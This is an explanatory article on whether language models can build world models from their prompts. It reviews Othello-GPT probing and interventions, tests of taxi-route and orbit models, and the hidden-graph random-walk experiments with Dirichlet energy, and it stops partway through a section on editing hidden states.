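# Can Language Models Build New World Models from Context?

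## What an in-context world model would be

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and after that its internal settings usually stay fixed. Its behaviour still varies between conversations because its predictions depend on the text a user supplies, called the prompt or context. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations will continue translating. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone.

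To build an in-context world model, a language model would have to work out from a prompt how a world absent from its training is arranged, and then answer questions about that world that the prompt doesn't directly answer. The world could be an invented town or the code of an unfamiliar program. Researchers disagree about how far current models can do this, partly because they mean different things by "model" and "new".

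### Inside a language model

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list, one layer after another. The list for one token at one layer is called that token's hidden state. In the Qwen models studied in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), a hidden state has between 2,560 and 5,120 numbers. Models built purely for research can be far smaller, such as those in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which have ten layers and use 128 numbers per token.

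Layers contain attention heads, components that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. As a result, "bank" has a different hidden state after a sentence about a river than after one about a loan. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

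The heads and layers process their input using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, so whatever a model learns in training is present in every later conversation. In-context learning does not change the weights. It works entirely through the hidden states that the prompt produces, so whatever the model learns this way is lost when the prompt is gone. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the two stores parametric memory and contextual memory.

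A model can answer correctly from what it learned in training or from what it reads in the prompt, and experimenters can't easily tell which it used. If a prompt describes the streets of Paris and the model then gives good directions, it may have ignored the description. For this reason, researchers often test models on invented worlds.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

The term "world model" is still used loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict the effects of actions, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some part of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In robotics and game-playing, engineers often build such a model deliberately, as a separate component. Nobody designs a language model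 to contain one, so the question is whether one has formed inside the network.

In *Language Models as World Models*, MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) describes a scale of world models, using the solar system as an example. A person can use a printed map to work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, but not where either planet will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show where the planets will be and predict the date of the next eclipse. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because the existing orbits are built into its gears. Answering that question requires a full simulation of the forces between the bodies, which takes far more effort to set up and run.

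Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* puts the lookup table, a fixed list of questions with their answers, at the bottom of the scale. One difference between a table and a map is that the map can store the same information in less space. For 25 words arranged on a five-by-five grid, a table of the route from each word to every other word needs 600 entries. A map needs only the 25 positions, because any route can be found by subtracting one position from another. The map can also be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when drawing it, such as which words lie in the same column, whereas the table covers only the questions listed in it.

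Somebody has to do the subtraction, though. Mitchell points out that maps and orreries are tools for a user, and that it is unclear what acts as the user when the map is inside a brain or a network. This problem matters a great deal for language models.

Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree, which depends on what questions a thing helps answer and how much work must still be done outside it. In 2024 he placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and higher on the scale when they had tools or room to write out intermediate steps. That placement may well be out of date because the language models he considered are now old, but the scale itself has held up better.

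### A definition that experimenters can test

Andreas's scale helps judge how good a world model is, but an experimenter also needs a way to tell whether a network contains one at all. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a formal test in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner.

The living room is the world, W. A camera turns the state of the room into data; call that step α. The network turns the data into commands for the motors. Now cut the network somewhere in the middle, so that its first half, f₁, produces hidden states and its second half, f₂, turns those into commands. Let φ be the operation of reducing the whole room to something simpler, here the robot's state on a floor plan. The network contains that floor plan as a world model if there is a simple function g such that, for any state w of the room,

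g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In other words, reading the robot's position out of the hidden states gives the same result as measuring it in the room, though in practice the match is approximate. It matters that g is simple, typically a linear function, because a sufficiently elaborate g could work out the position itself, and the match would then not show that the hidden states represent it.

Li and colleagues add conditions to screen out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could have extracted it from the raw data. It is *emergent* only if no simple function could recover it from the output, because otherwise the task more or less requires the network to represent it. It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example is a network trained on Amazon reviews in which a single unit tracked the reviewer's mood. Researchers could make the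 network write negative text by holding that unit at zero and positive text by holding it at one. Finally, a world model may be *local*, meaning that it operates only for some inputs. Anything a model builds from a prompt is local almost by definition.

High accuracy alone does not satisfy the definition. A program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences would never be wrong, yet Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Their definition also requires only a representation of the current state (a map, in Andreas's terms), not the ability to simulate what happens next (an orrery).

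The emergence condition is a problem for the central experiments on this subject. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave a model a random walk over a hidden grid whose nodes were labelled with unrelated words, and had it continue the walk. The right continuation is always a neighbour of the current word, so a model that does this well spreads its prediction over the neighbours. Averaging the grid positions of those predicted words gives roughly the position of the current word, so a simple function of the output recovers the map. Finding the grid in the hidden states is interesting, but the task nearly requires it to be there, so a stronger case for a world model needs a different task.

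### Inert and deployable representations

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for that stronger case. A representation is deployable in a context if it helps cause the response to that context. It is inert in that context if an observer could decode it but the response does not depend on it. It is flexibly deployable if it also helps cause responses in contexts other than the one that produced it.

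Suppose a lodger learns the layout of the streets by walking between a new flat and the station for a week. If the lodger then uses that layout to walk to the station again, the knowledge is deployable for the errand that produced it. If a neighbour asks the way from the bakery to the park, a route the lodger has never taken, and the lodger works it out from the same layout, the knowledge is flexibly deployable. But if the lodger reads out directions from a phone app instead, the knowledge is inert for that question because it played no part in the answer. This is true even though the lodger could have sketched the layout on request and had used it that morning. A representation is inert only relative to a context, so finding it inert in one task does not show that it is inert in others.

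Lepori and colleagues hold that, to have an in-context world model, a language model must build the structure from context and be able to use it flexibly. An inert representation does not count, however accurately it mirrors the world in the prompt. Matsutani and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, in which the model infers a world from observations and then performs a task over it. They include, as a special case, performing the same task that revealed the world. The narrower definition is better here, so an in-context world model must be built from the prompt alone and be usable for tasks other than the one that gave rise to it. Without the second requirement, continuing a walk would qualify, even though it might need little more than a list of which words have followed which.

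### What counts as new

The mildest kind of novelty is a new relation between known words. Park and colleagues give the example of a company using the familiar word "strawberry" to name a new product. Their hidden graphs are new in the same way. "Apple", "sand" and "math" are common words, and square grids, rings and honeycombs are common shapes. But the model cannot have learned in training which word goes where, because the experimenters assign the positions at random.

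A new combination of familiar structures requires more. An invented institution might have a chain of command shaped like a tree and a rota shaped like a ring, with rules that depend on both. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) studies roughly this kind of task. The complete task has zero probability in the training data, and the paper interprets it in terms of subtasks that training did cover.

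The hardest case is a structure of a kind absent from training. The evidence on it is mixed and comes mostly from small models trained from scratch. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained a transformer on linear functions and then showed it examples of a quadratic one. Given enough examples, it predicted about as well as a linear function fitted to them would, as if it could only use the family of functions it was trained on. Goddard and colleagues found a more encouraging result. They trained models on linear functions drawn from one part of the space of such functions, and once that part was wide enough, the models could handle functions from the whole space. But every function in that main experiment was linear, so the models were filling in a family they had partly seen.

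These results are hard to compare because researchers use terms differently. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls in-context learning "true" when a model handles a task vector (the coefficients of a linear function) that was not in its training set. Wang, Wang and colleagues would consider the same task familiar, because the training functions were also linear.

The graph experiments with ready-made language models can test whether a model learns new relations between known words. They cannot show that it has learned a new kind of structure, because grids and rings are common in its training text, as street plans, spreadsheets and board games. Testing for that requires control of the training data, which Wang, Chen and colleagues get by training models on mazes they generate. For this question, failures in the graph experiments are more informative than successes,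 because a model that cannot use a plain grid of common words has failed at an easier task than learning a new kind of structure.

### The wider range of in-context learning

Building a world model from a prompt is one of many abilities called in-context learning. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that the term should cover any case where earlier parts of a sequence help predict later parts. Repeating an item after a delay is a simple case. Working out what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" is slightly more complex. Still more complex cases include learning a task from solved examples, following instructions, and exploring an environment to find out how it works.

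This definition is so broad that it might seem empty, so Lampinen and colleagues focus on generalisation. They divide it into what a model can learn from context, the variety of formats it can learn from, and how flexibly it can apply what it has learned. For example, someone who has learned a function from examples with whole numbers might be able to apply it to fractions, or by analogy to the stops on a subway line. They also note that solved examples sometimes only help a model recall a task from its training. In some experiments, accuracy held up even when the examples had random answers.

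On this account, the model in the hidden-graph experiments only has to learn a familiar shape with shuffled labels, which is rather little, but it must apply what it learns very flexibly.

### From encoding to revision

To build a working model of a new world from a prompt, a language model must do three things in order. First, it must encode the structure, so that its hidden states come to reflect how the world is arranged. Second, it must retain that structure after the description ends. Retention is not automatic, because each hidden state belongs to one token at one place in the text, and the representation of "apple" in the middle of a walk may not carry over to "apple" in a question 200 words later. Third, it must use the structure on a task that did not appear in the description.

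An in-context world model should also be revisable. If a user adds to the prompt that a bridge has closed, every route that crossed it should change. This may be difficult. Andreas discusses edits to the facts stored in a model, such as making Sundar Pichai the head of Apple, that fail to carry through to related facts, and compares them to tearing out a piece of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest to stay consistent. Those edits changed the model's internals rather than adding sentences to a prompt, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

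A failure at any of these points can produce the same wrong answer, and a model can also answer correctly by using a shortcut that happens to work, without representing any underlying structure.

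## How to tell a world model from pattern matching

In this debate, pattern matching means predicting from regularities in past data without representing what produced them. Because it can give correct answers, as the stored list of tic-tac-toe games did, researchers test for a world model by looking inside a network or comparing its answers across many related inputs.

### Reading a board out of a network

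The best-known test case is Othello-GPT, a small language model of the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on game transcripts that listed the squares in order of play, without showing it the board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

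The model could have memorised its games, so the experimenters chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers used probes to find out whether the model kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the world, here whether a given square is empty, black or white. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while slightly more complex, nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong.

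To check that the nonlinear probe was not computing the board state itself, the experimenters trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose hidden states also carry some information about the moves. That probe got about 26% of squares wrong, so most of the computation of the board state had happened in the trained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white discs. The model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so "mine" and "yours" swap after every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while those for "black", "white" and "empty" stayed near 75%. A failed probe therefore shows only that the information is missing in the form the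 experimenters looked for. Even when a probe succeeds and shows that the information is present, the network may not use it.

### Changing the board

An intervention can settle whether the network uses the supposed world model. Experimenters edit the hidden states partway through the computation and check whether the output changes as the world model predicts. In Othello-GPT, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour, then let the model finish its prediction. If the model's predictions depend on the represented board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

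After the edit, the model's predictions mostly matched the altered board. They contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in training. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result just by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states.

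This is good evidence that the board representation helps cause the predictions, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are playable, so a simpler rule might be enough to predict legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these positions, which suggests that the network has more than one way to find them.

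Later work has mostly supported the finding that the network represents the board internally. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the probing to several other language models, so the original result was probably not specific to one network. But *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) found that a test can easily miss part of how a network uses its board representation.

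Researchers trained one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many opening sequences are legal in both games but produce different boards. A probe trained on one game could steer the network's predictions in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that other game. This result alone might suggest that the network treats the games alike.

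A small circuit in the network's middle layers tracked which game was being played. After openings that fitted both games, the network gave ordinary Othello 48% of the probability it placed on moves legal in only one game. Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by steering the circuit. Steering the next most relevant attention head in the same layer had no effect. Disabling the circuit only lowered the total probability on legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it multiplied the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game by about 100. Chawla and colleagues warn that behaviour on inputs where two worlds agree reveals little about behaviour where they conflict. Likewise, only inputs on which a world model and a shortcut would give different answers can help distinguish them.

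### Same place, same future

Researchers can also test a model without examining its internals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for worlds that can be described as a finite automaton. A finite automaton is a finite set of states, with rules for which actions each state allows and which state each action leads to.

A coin-operated turnstile is a simple finite automaton with two states, locked and unlocked. When it is locked, the only valid action is "coin", which unlocks it. When it is unlocked, "push" locks it again and another "coin" leaves it unlocked. Othello is also a finite automaton, with a very large number of boards as its states.

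A model that has learned the turnstile should treat "coin" and "coin, coin" alike, because both leave the turnstile unlocked and so allow the same continuations. It should treat "coin" and "coin, push" differently, because "push" can follow only the first. The two tests are whether the model allows the same continuations after sequences that reach the same state, and whether it tells apart sequences that reach different states.

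To make this exact, let M(s) be the set of continuations that the model allows after a sequence s. The model allows a continuation if it gives every step a probability above some threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments. If s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, the first test requires

M(s₁) = M(s₂).

Now suppose they lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of minimal continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, meaning that each stops at the first step that is invalid from q₂. The second test measures how much of B the model recognises:

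recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|.

The numerator counts the continuations in B that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂.

These continuations can be many steps long, so checking only the next step is a poor test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, played until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move from more than 99% of board states, but its recall would be zero.

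### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on directions through Manhattan, whose street map had 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves, such as "north" or "east". One model learned from the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and another from random walks through the streets.

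| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same state, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Different states told apart (recall) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns changed | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns changed | 8% | 100% |
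| Valid routes, 50% of turns changed | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns changed | 0% | 74% |

Both models were excellent by ordinary standards. The first model's routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible 97% of the time. But when two partial routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, it usually failed to treat them as the same situation.

The experimenters also tested the models with detours. At random moments, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. A navigator that tracks its location needs only the current intersection and the destination, so a forced turn should do little harm. The model trained on shortest routes could rarely recover. The model trained on random walks did far better, but random walks are full of odd turns, so detours were also much more familiar to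 it.

The same-state test is strict because a single mismatch among the 30 continuations sampled for each pair of sequences counts as a failure. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the model's directions were wrong. Still, the inconsistencies were more than occasional errors. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

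They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed the same-state test 98% of the time, while the version trained on championship games almost never passed. When they replaced one move in ten with another legal move, the random-game version still completed 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship version. Whether Othello-GPT has a coherent model of the game therefore depends on its training data. Like shortest routes, expert games cover a narrow range of situations, and a model can predict them well without learning what happens outside that range.

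### What a model learns from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model uses a world model when it learns something new. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalize from a few examples in some ways rather than others. If a model has learned the structure of a world, it should generalize from new examples in ways that fit that structure.

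For Othello, they assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and gave the trained model 100 examples, each consisting of a sequence of moves and the number for the resulting board. After a little further training on these examples, the model predicted the numbers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 different assignments and measured two things:

R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = P(different predictions | different boards)

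A model that generalises using the board should score high on both measures. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still had the right legal moves. The models had apparently kept about as much information about the board as their original task required.

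They had still learned something useful about it. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer reached 96% accuracy, while one trained from scratch reached 75%.

The paper's main experiment concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems besides orbits.

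Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the data were sufficient to find it.

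*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's design was partly to blame. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so two neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as two distant ones. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was too imprecise for calculating distances well. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them robust. When a model's context covered 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. When it covered only two, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

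A model that hasn't learned Newton's laws may still have learned Kepler's ellipses, which are also a world model and a rather good one for predicting orbits. A test built around one proposed structure can reject only that structure, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the experimenter to propose one. However, Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they have not shown that their models' predictions depend on either the ellipses or the forces. Their results with new models also don't establish that the original model had learned ellipses.

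### Rules of thumb in people and models

Vafa and colleagues conclude that their models behave as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They also cite researchers who examined the internals of an Othello network and found a collection of such rules rather than a single coherent procedure.

One objection is that people often reason this way too. A commuter may know several routes through a city but have little idea how they connect. The commuter might give different accounts of where one can go from the same street corner, depending on which route they were asked about. Nobody would conclude that the commuter has no model of the city, so it seems unfair to hold a network to a stricter standard.

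The objection is right that these tests should not be read as pass or fail, because a world model with errors is still a world model. Othello-GPT may well compute its representation of the board using many small rules, but the interventions show that its moves still depend on that representation.

But this does little to excuse the worst failures. The model trained on shortest routes failed on almost a third of its trips when only one turn in a hundred was changed, while a commuter forced off a familiar route can usually look around and carry on. None of these experiments tested people, so a direct comparison is guesswork. Someone who relies on a model for a new task still needs to know where its rules stop working, whether or not a person's rules would fail in the same place.

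### Controls for a world given in the prompt

Othello-GPT, the taxi models and the orbit models all learned about their worlds during training, from millions of examples. Othello-GPT's weights already contained the rules before a test game began, and the prompt supplied only the current position. These experiments show how to test for a world model, but they provide little evidence about whether a language model can build one from a prompt.

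The two papers by Vafa and colleagues include small tests that come closer. In 2024 they gave language models statements about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two lists of statements allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, it judged further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. In 2025 they gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, the path of a planet and the forces at ten points, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models predicted the forces at other points poorly. All of these models are now old. Success on the second test would also have been hard to interpret, because the models could have recalled Newton's law from training.

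An invented world, such as the hidden word grids described earlier, removes that problem. The test still needs controls for the other ways a model could answer without using the grid:

- *Withheld transitions.* Some of the tested pairs should never appear side by side in the walk. Lepori and colleagues use the rules "one step down" and "two steps down" for this reason. The walk contains the pairs for the first rule but not for the second, so a model cannot answer the second by repeating a pair it has seen.
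- *Shuffled observations.* A second prompt should contain the same words equally often, in an order that no longer follows the grid. If accuracy stays the same, the model was not getting its answers from the structure of the walk.
- *A task other than next-word prediction.* The Othello results suggest that models may keep little more than their task demands, and continuing a walk demands little. The question should therefore require something else, such as a direction or a distance.
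- *A copying baseline.* A simple program can look up what followed the current word earlier in the walk and repeat it. The model has to beat this program. Evidence from hidden states needs a similar check, because mixing each word's hidden state with those of its neighbours could produce a map-like pattern.
- *A guessing baseline.* On a four-by-four grid, a random word is right one time in 16. But for the "one step down" rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that guessing a random neighbour is right about 30% of the time on grids, and about 50% on a line. Ruling out words already used as answers in the examples can raise the odds further.
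- *An intervention with a matched control.* Almost any large enough edit to a network will damage its answers. Matsutani and colleagues therefore remove the small part of the hidden states that encodes the graph, and compare the damage with that from removing a random part of the same size. They point out that this controls for general damage, but not for the loss of other information that the task needs. The comparison in *MetaOthello* was more demanding, because the attention head used as a control was the next most relevant one in its layer.

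## How a random walk in the prompt reshapes word representations

Much of the debate about in-context world models goes back to the hidden-graph experiments of Park and colleagues. They started from a theory in cognitive science that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. In training, a model learns that "apple" belongs with "orange". If a prompt consistently puts "apple" next to "sand" instead, then under this theory "apple" should take on a new meaning, at least within that prompt. The experiments tested whether a model's hidden states change to reflect the new meaning.

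### Tracing a hidden graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. In these experiments the nodes were common words in random positions, and the edges formed a square grid, a ring or a honeycomb of hexagons.

For a grid, a program started at one node and repeatedly moved to a random neighbour, writing down each word it reached. The prompt was this list of words ("apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" and so on), with no instructions or mention of a grid. For rings, the program wrote down random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk, so only every other step in the text reliably followed an edge.

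In this task, called graph tracing, the model's score is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. If the neighbours of "car" are "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it scores 0.8. On a four-by-four grid, spreading the probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 0.19. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. In a later reproduction, the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* measured a score of about 0.90 for this model after roughly 1,000 words.

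### From hidden states to a picture

Park and colleagues computed one representation per word at a given layer by averaging the word's hidden states across its occurrences in the last 50 tokens of the walk. A single walk might miss some words in its last 50 steps, so they ran one prompt starting from each node and pooled the results.

For the four-by-four grid, this gives 16 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. To draw them, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and plotting the points along the first two gives a flat picture. PCA isn't given the graph's edges, so if the picture looks like the graph, the resemblance comes from the hidden states.

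As the walk grew longer, the picture came to look like the grid, with grid neighbours close together. The rings and honeycombs also appeared. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the experimenters had put them.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Park and colleagues also found it in four other Llama and Gemma models, although in the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appeared in the second and third components. Lepori and colleagues found it in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, but some of these formed the structure early and partly lost it as the walk went on. *Priors in Time* (2025) reproduced it with a walk of 500 tokens, and Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, extended it to more shapes, one of which seemed to need three dimensions.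 Researchers have since used graph tracing to test other kinds of network, as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026).

### Measuring the fit

A picture can mislead, because it discards all but two of the dimensions. Park and colleagues therefore also measured how well the full hidden states fit the graph, using a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

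Here hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the squared distances between neighbours, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. It counts every edge twice, once in each direction. The example below counts each edge once, which halves the energy but makes no other difference.

Suppose four words form a ring in the order apple, sand, math, bird, and their two-dimensional hidden states lie at the corners of a unit square in the same order. Each of the four edges has a squared length of 1, so the energy is 4. The two diagonals, apple–math and sand–bird, each have a squared length of 2. The total over all six pairs is 8, and the edges account for 0.5 of it.

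Swapping "apple" and "sand" without changing the ring raises the energy to 6. The edges apple–sand and math–bird still have a squared length of 1, but sand–math and bird–apple now run along the diagonals and have a squared length of 2. The total is still 8 because the words occupy the same four corners, so the ratio rises to 0.75. If all six pairs were equally far apart, the hidden states would carry no information about the ring, and the ratio would be 4/6, or about 0.67.

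The ratio is useful because the energy also depends on scale. Halving the sides of the square cuts the energy from 4 to 1, although the words are no better arranged. Lepori and colleagues therefore divide the energy by the total squared distance. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with hidden states rescaled to a standard spread, and got similar but noisier results.

### Why low energy draws the graph

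The energy of an arrangement is the sum of the energies along each of its dimensions, so it helps to consider one dimension at a time. Give each of the four words a single number, with the squares of the numbers adding up to 1 to fix the scale. Every such assignment is a mixture of these four patterns:

| Pattern | apple | sand | math | bird | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
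| One side against the other | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | 2 |
| Top against bottom | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | 2 |
| Alternating | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | 4 |

The pattern with the lowest energy puts every word at the same point. This reduces the energy to zero, but the pattern has to be excluded because it contains no information about the graph. A model whose hidden states looked like this could not tell the words apart.

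The next two patterns are the non-constant ones that change most gradually around the ring. Using them as horizontal and vertical coordinates puts "apple" at (½, ½), "sand" at (½, −½), "math" at (−½, −½) and "bird" at (−½, ½), which are the corners of a unit square in the right order. This is called a spectral embedding, a standard way to draw a graph when only its edges are known. It usually works well, but two nodes can land on the same point, according to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania.

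Park and colleagues proved that PCA would produce exactly this drawing if the hidden states had the lowest possible energy while keeping some minimum spread in several directions. Without the minimum spread, all the words could collapse onto a line or a point. PCA removes the all-equal pattern because it subtracts the average of the points before looking for directions.

The drawings from Llama-3.1-8B were close to this prediction. The first two components matched the spectral embedding with scores of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the honeycomb, where 1 is a perfect match. Park and colleagues proposed that the model does something like searching for a low-energy arrangement as it processes the prompt.

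Two of the same researchers later argued against that explanation. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) treats the falling energy as a side effect of averaging. If attention repeatedly mixes each word's hidden state with those of its neighbours, differences between neighbours shrink fastest. In the four-word ring, suppose each number is replaced with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's number. This removes the alternating pattern in one step, because ½ × ½ + 2 × ¼ × (−½) = 0. The two middle patterns shrink by half, and the all-equal pattern doesn't change. Once PCA removes the all-equal pattern, only the square is left, so averaging can produce the square without any search for it.

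This account also explains why the energy never reached zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues found that the total energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the smoothest patterns grew. The account also explains why the drawings were squashed around the edge of the grid. Park and colleagues had attributed this to the walk visiting edge words less often, but Yang and colleagues attribute it to attention. In their theory, attention gives more weight to words that occur more often, so the drawing is of a slightly different graph.

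They also tested the prediction that averaging would smooth out occasional errors. They made the walk jump to a random word 1% of the time, and with a long enough context, the model's own predictions stopped including such jumps. The theory assumes a particular pattern of attention without explaining how it arises, but that pattern accounted for over 70% of the attention in the real model.

### A slow phase and a fast phase

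As the walk grew longer, accuracy improved slowly at first and then, from a fairly definite point, much faster. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast phase began. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. The order of events fits that reading, but it would also fit a single process that shows up in the hidden states before it shows up in the answers.

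They compared the accuracy curve with a simple alternative, in which the model copies a neighbour as soon as it has seen the current word once. On a graph of n words, the chance that a given word has appeared after l random draws is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

For a ring of 50 words, this is already 87% after 100 draws. The real curve had a different shape, and requiring two earlier sightings instead of one did not fix the mismatch. The comparison rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two sightings, but not one that copies more reliably as the number of examples grows.

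Larger graphs needed longer walks before the fast phase began. On m-by-m grids, the required length grew as a power law in m, so each doubling of m multiplied it by the same factor. Some growth is unsurprising, because a larger grid has more edges to reveal.

Park and colleagues tentatively compare the change of pace with percolation. In bond percolation, one adds edges at random between isolated nodes. At first only small clusters form, but past a critical number of edges, a large connected cluster appears. This relates to energy because, while a graph is still in separate pieces, a zero-energy arrangement can put each piece at its own point. Such an arrangement shows only which piece a word belongs to, so no drawing could appear until the pieces join.

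The researchers call the analogy loose and say that testing it would require graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100. The analogy is also harder to apply to the grids. Each step of a walk begins where the last one ended, so the edges it reveals always form one connected piece. Separate clusters could exist only if the model picked up some steps and missed others.

### Moving a word on the map

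To test whether the drawing affects the predictions, Park and colleagues edited the hidden state of the last word in the walk. They replaced only its first two or three principal components with the average values for another word. If the drawing does affect the predictions, moving the hidden state for "apple" to the position of "math" should make the model predict a neighbour of "math". The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new word.

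| Edit | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

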